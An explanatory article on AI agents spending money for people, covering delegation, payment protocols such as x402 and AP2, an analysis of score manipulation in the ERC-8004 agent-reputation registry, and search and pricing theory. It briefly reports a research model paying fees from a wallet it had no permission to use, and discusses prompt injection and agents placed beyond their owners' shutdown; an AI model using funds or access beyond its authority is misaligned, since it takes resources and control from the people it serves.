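# Economic activity by AI agents and human control of resources

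## What counts as an AI agent's economic activity, and what control of resources means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can take actions such as spending money. These agents now search for goods, compare offers, negotiate, place orders and pay, often without a person approving each step. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have begun to study what happens to prices, incomes and people's control of their own property when software makes more of these decisions.

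Conclusions about AI agents' economic activity depend a good deal on what is counted. The term "agent economy" covers both a program that writes a company's code and a trading bot with its own funds, which have little in common beyond the kind of model they run on.

### Agents, principals and transactions

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on agents in digital markets, uses the word for any stakeholder that deploys an agent. If a customer's agent puts questions to a shop's agent before a sale, the customer and the shop are therefore both principals.

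Other sources define these terms similarly, but not uniformly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). The OECD's summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy. It reserves "agentic AI" for groups of coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer with little supervision. For economic purposes, whether a person made the choice to purchase something matters more than how many agents were involved.

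An agent transaction is an exchange in which an AI agent, rather than a person, decides to buy, sell or pay on at least one side. If an assistant compares twenty kettles and a person presses "buy", the person has made the purchase. If the person asks for a decent kettle under £40 and the assistant chooses and orders one, that is an agent transaction, even though the person set the limit. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also distinguish agents that recommend from agents that purchase. The distinction is less clear when someone accepts every first recommendation without reading it, because the assistant is then in effect making the decision, although payment records would not show this.

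### Work and market decisions

Much of what agents do for a business involves no transaction. Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI released in May 2025, carries out long software tasks. A firm can use it to write a program that a programmer might otherwise have written, while the firm's managers still decide what to buy and from whom. By contrast, an agent that picks the firm's supplier of server space makes a market decision. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents in markets and agents within organisations separately in their survey, since markets raise questions about prices, search and bargaining, and organisations about production and the size of firms.

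Estimates of the agent economy often mix the money that agents direct with the work that they do. Suppose one agent chooses the supplier for a $1 million steel order, which would have taken $1,000 of a buyer's time, and another writes software that would have cost $20,000 in programmers' wages. A measure of money directed counts $1 million for the steel order and nothing for the software. A measure of work done counts $1,000 for the steel order and $20,000 for the software. Either measure is legitimate, but their sum is meaningless, and a forecast of the sales that agents will handle is no guide to how much of national income they will produce.

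Some jobs involve both work and control of resources. Hadfield and Koh mention an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent with that goal would have to do work, such as writing listings and answering customers, and also decide what to stock and what to charge.

### Title, direction and benefit

Control of a resource has three parts. Title is legal ownership, direction is the power to decide how the resource is used, and benefit is the gain from it. For most things that people own, the owner has all three. The owner of a flat, for example, decides whether to let it and keeps the rent. But the parts could be divided between people long before AI. A trustee may own and manage a house for a child who receives the income.

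In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney (2026) argues that human institutions bundle identity, competence, execution, ownership, commitment and settlement because this suits beings who have private minds, learn skills instead of copying them, and each persist as one person. Engineered agents need not share those constraints, so software gives people many more ways to separate these elements. Gurney's simulation applies different institutional forms to the copying of an agent's competence. The copy can become an independent supplier, it can be licensed capacity that adds no new participant to the market, or one economic position can split into successors that inherit some obligations and not others. The copying is technically the same in each case, so the rules around it determine who owns the copy and who collects what it earns.

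### Four cases of growing independence

The table applies the three parts of control to four cases, and adds the practical question of who can stop a payment.

| Case | Who owns the money | Who decides | Who gains | Who can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script pays a fixed bill | The householder | The householder, in advance | The householder and the company that sent the bill | The householder or the bank, before the due date |
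| An assistant shops within a budget | The shopper | The shopper sets the limit; the agent picks the product, seller and moment | The shopper, less the cost of poor choices, and the seller | The shopper or the card issuer |
| Two agents bargain for two people | Each person owns their own funds | The two agents settle the terms between them | Both people, in shares that depend partly on their agents | Either person, until their agent commits |
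| An agent holds a wallet nobody reviews | Usually whoever funded it | The agent | Whoever can withdraw the proceeds, and whomever the agent pays | Often nobody, once the payment has gone |

The script is a baseline and involves no agent transaction. It has no model, and there is nothing to choose because the householder has fixed the payee, the amount and the date.

A shopping assistant has discretion, so it may misunderstand what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues attribute failures to principals being unable to state everything they want, or to agents misreading what they do state. The problem grows with the number of things the principal cares about. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of features, such as the commute and the layout. An agent with the same formal authority therefore decides far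 more when buying a house than when selling one. Shahidi and colleagues add that a well-designed agent must be able to tell when to act alone and when to defer to its principal. A budget limits the money at risk but does little to improve the agent's choices within that limit.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates bargaining between agents with a hypothetical case in which two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their assistants bid for it and negotiate with a third agent that handles the booking. One traveller cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. One assistant gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on something its user values more. The travellers chose their assistants and gave them instructions, but neither chose this settlement, which also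 depended on a stranger's software. Neither could easily have intervened, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

A real case of an unreviewed wallet began on 20 February 2026, when, as ForkLog reported, the developer Nick Pash gave an AI bot called Lobstar Wilde a funded cryptocurrency wallet. Two days later the bot sent a stranger on the social network X its entire holding of a memecoin, a token that people trade mainly as a joke or a gamble. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put the transfer at 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth roughly $250,000, and attributed it to a software bug. Switching off the bot afterwards would not have brought the tokens back. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two fields, list irreversibility among the characteristic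 features of cryptocurrencies. The person who can stop an agent may therefore not be the one who can stop its payment, and there may be no one who can stop the payment.

A wallet alone does not put an agent beyond human control. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the capacity to act on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from execution autonomy, or resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet lets software pay without waiting for approval, but it provides neither kind of autonomy, and the operator can still turn off the server.

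Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe how that safeguard can fail. The principal of a money-making agent ordinarily holds the owner keys (title), sets the objective (direction) and takes the surplus (benefit). But a developer can run the agent on a decentralised network and let sealed hardware generate its keys, so that not even the developer can extract them or sign in the agent's place. If the principal then dies or loses the owner keys, the agent can go on trading for as long as its wallet covers its running costs. Even with a will and a court order, the heirs may have nobody to serve them on. The scenario is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, but Hu and Fangting also point to an existing system, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold wallets and issue tokens to pay for their own operation. Their concern applies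 to agents that someone has deliberately set up this way; an ordinary agent on a company's servers fits Allen and colleagues' description better.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, contrasts agents that hold their own wallets with agents that act as legally accountable extensions of a particular person. To combine speed with control, it puts forward a third arrangement, in which agents transact at machine speed within limits that a person sets and cryptography enforces. An agent can also direct resources without any authority to do so. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported that a research model paid fees on a test network, in tokens of little real value, from a wallet it had no permission to use.

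### A pension fund that an agent manages

Large institutions can lose direction of their resources less dramatically. For example, the human trustees of a pension fund might hand its investments to an agent that chooses which companies to finance, when to sell, and how to vote the fund's shares. The fund would still hold title to every share and bond, and its members would still benefit through their pensions, perhaps larger ones than before, but the agent would direct the investments.

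The members already had little direction over the fund, because they had left it to trustees, who left much of it to professional managers. But those managers were people whom the trustees could question and who could refuse an instruction. The trustees can still dismiss the agent, which is a form of direction, but the value of that right depends on whether they can judge the agent's decisions and run the fund without it. If the staff who once managed the money have left and every available replacement is a similar agent, dismissal changes little except the supplier. Someone who looked only at the fund's ownership records and pension payments would not notice the problem.

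Pension funds are mostly at an earlier stage than this. Cohen Milstein's *A Governance Imperative* (2026) reports that AI tools now draft investment memoranda, summarise managers' reports and model portfolio risk. In The Institutional Edge's *Leapfrogging to Multi-Agentic Systems* (2025), a podcast episode, Antonio Rodriguez, director of investments at Building Service 32BJ Benefit Funds, argues for using agents for operational tasks first and investment decisions later. *CPP Investments on how AI redefines core investing roles and processes* (2026) reports that funds are still working out who inside them should answer for AI. Drafting a memorandum is work rather than a market decision, but trustees who approve whatever it recommends have already given up some direction, even without a formal transfer of authority.

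### Where agent markets come from and how far they touch the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, look at whole markets rather than single agents or pairs. They call a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another a "sandbox economy", and classify such economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether people build the economy deliberately or it arises spontaneously as agents come into wide use. Permeability is the extent to which the agents' markets and the human economy affect each other.

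*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source simulated market for controlled experiments. This market is both deliberate and impermeable, so nobody loses real money if an agent falls for a manipulative seller. For a deliberate and permeable economy, Tomašev and colleagues propose pilot schemes supervised by a regulator, in which agents might help run a university campus's energy grid or allocate water in a farming district. People would design the market, and its results would determine where real electricity or water goes.

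An agent economy is unlikely to be both spontaneous and impermeable, because someone normally has to build the barrier that seals it off. Zhang and Shang (2026) give the nearest example in *AI Agent Economics*. They placed six agents in each of 24 closed worlds for 25 days. The agents spent "energy" to stay active and earned it by solving cybersecurity puzzles. The rules permitted transfers and elections but prescribed no economic strategy. Agents began to make transfers and loans, and in some worlds they exchanged votes for access to work. In a separate world that offered no productive work, agents exchanged messages but made no transfers. The agents therefore traded without instruction, but only in worlds where the researchers had created the scarcity and set the rules.

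The remaining combination, spontaneous and permeable, results when people send their assistants to shop, book and trade in existing markets. Tomašev and colleagues treat the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning about it. Automated trading programs, far simpler than today's agents, are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices faster than people could react. Because this happened in a real market rather than a sealed simulation, it affected real investors.

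Tomašev and colleagues expect this last kind of economy to arise by default, because companies release agents for their own reasons and common technical standards let those agents connect to one another and to outside services. A fully sealed agent economy would be useless to everyone, since agents need access to the human economy for tasks such as booking a traveller's hotel. Most importantly, permeability results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it, so reducing it means solving a collective-action problem. A firm that confined its own agents to a sealed market would lose customers to its rivals and leave the overall boundary almost as open as before.

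This argument is about incentives, and Tomašev and colleagues treat its conclusion as a working assumption that holds unless something changes. They allow that practical difficulties in dealings between people and agents might create some separation on their own, and that regulators may require sealed testing in high-risk sectors before agents go further. Shahidi and colleagues note that platforms can choose whether to work with rival firms' agents or exclude them. A company with a large enough marketplace can therefore close much of the boundary by itself and on its own terms, and the people whose agents it shuts out would have no say in where the boundary runs.

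## How agents pay, prove authority and identify themselves

Most online payment systems are designed for a person to open an account, type in card details and press a button, and an agent working alone may get stuck at any of these steps. Since 2025, several companies have published protocols (agreed formats for messages between computers) that let software complete a purchase. The protocols differ in how much control they leave to the principal.

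### A one-cent purchase, step by step

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed x402, one of the simplest of these protocols. Fortune (2026) traces the name to "402 Payment Required", an error message that early internet engineers defined. Suppose an agent is preparing a market report and needs one figure from a data company that charges a cent per query. Under the *x402 Specification v2*, the purchase goes as follows:

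1. The agent's software requests the data, much as a browser requests a web page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and attaches a quote with the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a time limit. In the specification's example the amount is 10,000 units of USDC, a stablecoin that tracks the US dollar. One USDC contains a million units, so the price is one cent. The time limit is 60 seconds.
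3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation with its private key, the secret number that controls the wallet. The authorisation states the payer, the payee, the amount and the period in which it is valid, and includes a random number that makes it unique. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the time and the match with the quote. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
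5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves the cent from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. This is the settlement, and it produces a transaction number that the server can pass on as a record.
6. The server sends the data.

The random number prevents anyone from using the authorisation twice. As Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains, each authorisation covers one transfer of one exact amount, so the seller gets no permission to charge the wallet again.

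That protects the buyer from the seller but does little to protect the principal from the agent. An agent could spend $1,000 by signing 100,000 one-cent authorisations, and each would pass the facilitator's checks. The specification leaves budgets to the buyer's own software, so whoever sets up the wallet has to add the spending limit.

Coinbase also describes looser arrangements. In one, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges only for what the job used. In another, the seller settles many payments together later. A maximum suits services whose cost is unknown in advance, but the buyer then relies on the seller to measure usage honestly.

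### When the seller takes the money and does not deliver

In that case the buyer loses its cent. The specification has error codes for payment faults, such as an empty wallet, an expired authorisation or the wrong recipient, but none for data that never arrives or is wrong. It also has no message for requesting a refund or opening a dispute. Nobody can reverse the transfer, so the buyer gets its money back only if the seller sends a new payment.

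Who bears the risk depends on whether the seller settles the payment before or after delivering. In Fireblocks' version, the server settles the payment before returning the data, so the buyer bears the risk. Figment's *x402 Facilitator* advises sellers to check a payment before doing any work and to settle it with a separate call. A seller that delivers between those two calls bears the risk, because the check does not reserve the buyer's money and the agent could spend it elsewhere before settlement.

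Losing one cent hardly matters, and an agent can protect itself by buying a single query before it buys a thousand. This test works against a seller that delivers nothing. It works less well against one that delivers plausible but inaccurate data. A dishonest seller could also collect $10,000 by taking one cent from each of a million buyers, none of whom would lose enough to have a reason to pursue it.

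### Why card fees rule out one-cent sales

Card processors commonly charge online sellers a fixed fee of about 30 cents per payment, plus a percentage. On a one-cent sale, the fixed fee alone would leave the seller with a loss of about 29 cents. The fee takes 60% of the revenue from a 50-cent sale and 3% from a $10 sale. *Machine payments*, a guide from the payment company Stripe for businesses that sell to agents, sets minimum payments of $0.50 by card and 0.01 USDC by stablecoin.

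Sellers can spread the fixed fee over many purchases by bundling them. A data company could sell 1,000 queries for a single $10 card payment. But the buyer has to open an account and pay in advance, which usually requires a person. Bundling also wastes money when an agent consults many sources once each. To ask 50 companies one question each, it would have to buy $500 of credit and would use only 50 cents of it.

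Stablecoins avoid the fixed card fee, so a seller can charge a stranger one cent for one query. Payments incur a blockchain network fee instead, which is well under a cent on some networks. A fee of 0.2 cents would still take a fifth of a one-cent sale. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, reduces the fee per payment by collecting many signed authorisations and settling the net amounts together, so each batch incurs only one network fee.

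The saving comes with less protection for the buyer. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, but a buyer who pays in stablecoins through x402 has no equivalent party to complain to.

### MPP, for machines that pay by card or stablecoin

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain start-up, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Its payment exchange resembles that of x402. According to Stripe's *MPP*, the server returns a 402 reply with the payment details, the agent authorises the payment and repeats the request, and the server returns the resource with a receipt. MPP mainly adds a choice of payment method. Visa wrote the specification for card payments, and the protocol's overview, *Machine Payments Protocol*, also lists bank transfers. MPP's designers have proposed the protocol's specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains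 many of the internet's technical standards.

For card payments, the customer gives the agent a Shared Payment Token, which lets it use the card within usage and expiry limits. MPP's card option therefore includes the kind of cap that x402 leaves to the wallet. For charges of less than a cent, a seller can open a session, add up the charges and settle once they total at least 0.01 USDC.

Stripe pays the proceeds into the seller's ordinary Stripe balance and lets the seller issue refunds with the usual tools. An honest seller can therefore correct a mistake easily, but a buyer who pays in stablecoins still cannot force a refund.

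Both MPP and x402 are working services in late 2026, but their availability doesn't show how much agents spend through them. Stripe offers MPP card payments to businesses in every US state, and stablecoin payments in every state except New York. It also supports x402, so a seller doesn't have to choose between the two.

### ACP, for shopping inside an assistant

OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for ordinary shopping. It launched in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. TestingCatalog reported at launch that users had to confirm each purchase and that the payment token had a restricted scope. The shop remained the merchant of record, the business formally responsible for the sale. Because a person made the final decision, such a purchase was not an agent transaction.

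OpenAI has since moved away from that design. According to TechInformed, the company acknowledged on 24 March 2026 that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and extended ACP to carry merchants' catalogues into ChatGPT for search and comparison. *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026), an article for the payment company Checkout.com, describes a new arrangement in which the AI finds products and merchants run the checkout. ACP thus remained in use in 2026, with more emphasis on finding goods than on paying for them. Shoppers approve the payment on the merchant's terms, but the assistant still influences which products they see.

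### AP2, for proof of what the user authorised

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It addresses purchases that an agent completes while its user is away, when a shop has no direct evidence that anyone wanted the goods. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on signed documents called mandates. The shop verifies a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet) verifies a Payment Mandate, which covers the money. A cryptographic link between the two mandates prevents anyone from using a payment approved for one basket to buy another.

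If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If the user is absent, they sign an "open" mandate in advance that sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorises the agent to buy one pair of a specific limited-edition gold trainer from one named shop for up to $200, and the permission lasts an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and signs the closed mandate. The shop and the credential provider check the purchase against the limits, and a purchase at $205 or from a different shop would fail.

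Users can also set a total budget, restrict payment dates, or allow a fixed number of repeat purchases. If a shop cannot tell whether a purchase meets these limits, it can ask the user to approve it directly.

AP2 requires approval to take place on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model involved. The protocol assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text on a web page or in a message for an instruction. It therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

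One weakness is that an agent might use the same open mandate at two shops before either reports back. AP2 forbids this and recommends that ordinary code guard the agent's signing key. It allows credential providers and payment networks to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to, so how well the limit holds depends partly on these companies.

AP2 is less mature as a service than x402 or MPP. Its sample programs use mock payment providers, and its documentation describes fully delegated purchases as a near-future feature. Work on the core specification has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. AP2 can work with cards or with x402, and it would add the evidence of authority that x402 lacks.

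### Why a valid signature does not prove that the user wanted the purchase

A digital signature shows that whoever controls a particular key signed a particular document, and that nobody has altered the document since. In an x402 purchase, the agent's software can usually use the key, so the signature shows only that the software signed. AP2 ties the signature more closely to the user, but the user doesn't always sign. In one of its two models, the company that provides the agent signs after obtaining the user's consent, and the shop has to trust that the company asked.

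Even a user's signature is imperfect evidence of what the user wanted, because the agent drafts the mandate. Suppose someone asks for a quiet fan. The agent proposes a noisy model, either because it misread the product page or because a dishonest seller planted misleading text there. The user glances at the price and approves. The signature is valid and the purchase is within every limit, but the fan is not the quiet one the user asked for.

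The FAQ in AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as the answer to mistaken purchases. The security chapter makes the weaker claim that limits cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. This is easier to defend, because a spending limit does not improve the agent's choices within it. The user can reduce the risk by naming an exact product, but then the agent has little left to decide.

Mandates and receipts are still useful evidence after something goes wrong because they record what each party approved. AP2 leaves it to others to handle disputes, and who bears the loss depends on the law.

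### Where a person can intervene

| System | Set a limit | Approve | Reverse | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | In the wallet's software; the protocol has no budget | Only if the wallet asks before signing | Only if the seller sends the money back | Before the agent signs |
| MPP by card | In the payment token, through usage and expiry limits | When granting the token | Refund from the seller, or a dispute with the card issuer | Before the agent uses the token, or by blocking the card |
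| MPP by stablecoin | In the wallet's software | Only if the wallet asks before signing | Refund from the seller | Before the agent signs |
| ACP | By choosing what to buy; the payment token also has a restricted scope | At the final confirmation or the merchant's checkout | Through the merchant or the card issuer | By not confirming |
| AP2 | In the open mandate: amount, budget, shop, items, dates | On the trusted surface, for the final basket or for limits in advance | Depends on the payment method | Before the agent signs the closed mandate, or by letting the open one expire |

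Whether anyone can undo a purchase depends mostly on how it was paid for. If an AP2 purchase is made by card, the user can take the mandate to the card issuer as evidence. The mandate is equally good evidence for a purchase made through x402, but there is no issuer to consider it. Because the cheapest purchases go through x402, they are the hardest to reverse. For these purchases, a limit on total spending protects the user better than any remedy afterwards, since nobody will review a thousand one-cent payments one by one.

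### Identity and reputation on ERC-8004

An agent may also need to identify the party it is dealing with. AI companies are working on common standards for agents, but so far the reported aim is communication. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on 22 November that rival companies were jointly developing protocols for agents to communicate with one another. In October, Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba were transferring agent technologies to a neutral foundation, also to avoid fragmentation. A shared protocol for communication lets one agent read another's offer, but it doesn't transfer money or show whether the offer is honest.

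ERC-8004, launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, is an attempt to fill that gap with public registries that anyone can use. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner can transfer, and a link to a file describing the agent's services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients. A Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but had not reached the main blockchains by mid-May 2026.

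*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test of the system so far. It covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
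| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three blockchains, only about 7% of registrations had both a valid file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. There are therefore far fewer working agents than registrations. Some incomplete registrations are harmless, since a developer may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and platforms register identities in bulk for their users. A registration identifies a wallet but not the person behind it, and because the token is transferable, an agent's ratings can pass to a new owner.

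The reputation scores have more serious faults. ERC-8004 lets reviewers decide what a rating measures, so the same field contains marks out of five, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average of whatever ratings the caller selects. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero.

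Capping each rating at 100 would prevent that attack, but inflating a score would still be cheap. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach a score of 90. For example, one more rating of 100 would raise an agent with two ratings that average 85 to 90. One rating costs $0.0027 on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in x402 payments, about 259 times as much.

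The registry does not require reviewers to have dealt with the agent they rate. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry bars only an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating the agent, and an owner can evade this by opening another wallet.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when their wallets received their first funds from the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a business can fund wallets for many unrelated customers. The evidence is stronger for the largest groups, whose members went through long lists of agents and gave similar scores with the same labels. ERC-8004's designers anticipated some of this. In the specification, they warn against averaging unfiltered ratings and expect outside services to screen reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found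 that the reviewer-reputation layer the specification relies on did not yet exist.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a settled x402 payment. That would make false ratings harder to produce but not end them. An owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet, get back everything except the fees, and leave a rating with genuine proof of payment. They therefore also propose grouping wallets by their source of funds, limiting each group's influence, and making a rating cost more as its influence grows.

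## What economic theory says about markets in which agents act for people

In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when a manager could buy every task from outsiders. He answered that buying has costs of its own, because someone has to learn the prices, negotiate the terms, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs. A company that needs a lawyer twice a year hires one by the hour, but a company that needs one every morning puts a lawyer on the payroll, because it would otherwise have to negotiate the same terms 250 times a year. An AI agent that can buy one query for a cent, without opening an account, avoids a small part of these costs.

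Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents can do most of this work very cheaply. An agent can request many quotes at once, book the best one and monitor whether the seller delivers. People often settle a negotiation because they are short of time. An agent mainly needs computing power, so it could start haggling over a summer rental more than a year ahead while handling many other negotiations. Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. For example, a job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but the applicant's agent could ask under a rule, set in advance, that no lawful question counts against anyone.

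Patient agents can also prevent deals. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100 for a bicycle and its owner would accept £40. The buyer tells an agent to pay no more than £60, and the owner tells another to accept no less than £80. Either instruction would get a better price from a flexible opponent, but together they prevent a sale that would have made the two people £60 better off in total. Hadfield and Koh point out that preferences of this kind are difficult to give to a human negotiator and much easier to give to software. They warn of a race to the bottom in which everyone picks a tougher agent.

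A fall in transaction costs does not necessarily shift work from firms to markets. Coase compared the cost of using a market with the cost of organising the same work inside a firm, and AI may reduce both. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents inside a firm can share information almost instantly and need not shirk. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs abruptly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one of a few large firms, each active in many industries. The outcome depends on which cost falls faster, and economists cannot determine that from theory alone.

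### How many quotes an agent should collect

A small example shows why cheap search matters. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each quote costs the buyer *c* in time or money. A buyer who collects *n* quotes can expect the lowest to be 1/(*n* + 1), because *n* random points divide a line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The buyer's expected total cost is therefore

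1/(*n* + 1) + *cn*.

One more quote lowers the expected price by about 1/(*n* + 1)². The buyer should stop when that saving is no larger than *c*, which gives *n* + 1 = 1/√*c*.

If one unit is £100, a person who spends £4 worth of time on each quote has a *c* of 0.04 and should collect 4 quotes. An agent that can get a quote for a penny has a *c* of 0.0001 and should collect 99. The expected price falls from £20 to £1, and the expected total, including the cost of search, falls from £36 to £1.99.

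These savings depend on sellers keeping their prices fixed and being able to answer any number of requests at no cost. Neither is likely once most buyers have agents.

### Sellers change their prices

When a buyer collects 4 quotes, a seller who asks £50 makes the sale if the other three all ask more, which happens one time in eight. When a buyer collects 99 quotes, that seller has practically no chance. Sellers will respond, but not always by charging less. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ, and firms can make their prices harder to compare.

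*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the effect on consumers depends on whether agents make search easier or more thorough. Easier search leaves consumers at least as well off, even after sellers adjust their prices, although the proof covers only markets in which the firms that buyers still consider are all alike. More thorough search can leave consumers worse off. Suppose ten caterers look suitable on their websites, but an agent's detailed questions show that only two can handle a guest's allergy on the right date. The customer avoids a bad match, but each of those two caterers now has one rival instead of nine and can charge more. The price increase can outweigh the benefit of the better match.

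Prices can also rise because a seller normally charges everyone the same amount. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, of high, middle and low quality. An assistant shows each shopper the two that suit them best, so some shoppers see the middle product beside the expensive one and others see it beside the cheap one. Suppose the middle product's maker sells to 100 of the first group at £10 and could win 40 of the second by charging £7. Everyone would then pay £7, and revenue would fall from £1,000 to £980. The maker therefore keeps the higher price and gives up the poorer customers, even though the assistant shows them the product.

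Guo and colleagues also find that an assistant can rank products correctly and still leave a shopper worse off. A shopper might value the best product at £100 and the middle one at £80. Before the assistant arrives, the shopper sees the best product at £60 beside a much worse one and buys it, for a gain of £40. After the assistant arrives, competition cuts the best product's price to £55, and the assistant lists it first, with the middle product second at £42. The shopper notices the £13 difference in price more than the difference in quality and buys the middle product, for a gain of £38. An agent that bought the best product would have delivered a gain of £45 at these prices. However, delegation can also let makers of better products charge more, because an agent gives full weight to quality differences that shoppers tend to underrate.

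Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated 30 car-rental markets in which language models played both renters and sellers. The rental contracts had hidden fees, including a pre-selected extra that an assistant could cancel. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond, but $8.70 when they could, because the sellers then raised the daily rate while cutting the fees.

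Older theory predicts that people without assistants pay for the savings of people who have them, since they face the higher daily rate and still incur the fees. Using a simpler model, Huang and Xiao predicted that this would cost them $3.60 a day. In the full simulation, the change was $0.38, which could not be distinguished from zero. It was small because sellers who dropped a fee dropped it for everyone. But the simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while field tracking has found that at most 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement, so real firms may have more to gain from keeping hidden fees.

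### Sellers are flooded with requests

In the search example, a buyer with an agent sends 99 requests instead of 4 and still buys only once. Suppose each reply costs a seller 50p. The table compares the two cases with a third, in which sellers charge the agent 50p per quote.

| | Person searches, £4 a quote | Agent searches, 1p a quote | Agent searches and pays sellers 50p a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
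| Quotes collected | 4 | 99 | 13 |
| Expected lowest price | £20.00 | £1.00 | £7.14 |
| Buyer's search cost, with any fee | £16.00 | £0.99 | £6.63 |
| Buyer's total | £36.00 | £1.99 | £13.77 |
| Spent by both sides on searching and replying | £18.00 | £50.49 | £6.63 |

Free requests are best for the individual buyer, but they nearly triple what the two sides together spend on search. Most of the extra quotes save the buyer a few pence and cost a seller 50p. If sellers charge for replies, the buyer still pays far less than a person would, and sellers recover their costs. Shahidi and colleagues see the same logic in "pay-per-crawl", a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge agents for access. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models the reverse case, in which sellers buy computing credits and give them to agents to cover the cost of inspecting the sellers'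 products. Consumers in the model do better when these credits are cheaper.

Job markets are harder to fix with a small fee, because an application is also supposed to show that the applicant is serious. Agents can write a tailored cover letter for every vacancy, so employers receive more applications and learn less from each. One remedy is to ration applications. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites work by Arnosti and colleagues showing that too many applications destroy much of a matching platform's value, and that limiting or redirecting them restores it.

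Leaving employers to screen the flood of applications may not work as well. According to *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a screening rule can be the best one for an employer and still make applicants spend almost everything they stand to gain from being admitted. In the same setting, the employer could have chosen equally well by ranking applicants on facts it could already see, without requiring them to spend anything. It therefore has no reason of its own to prefer the rule that is better for applicants.

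### Closed platforms and open networks

An agent can compare only the sellers it can reach. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors the way a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may favour the platform's own offers or ignore cheaper ones elsewhere.

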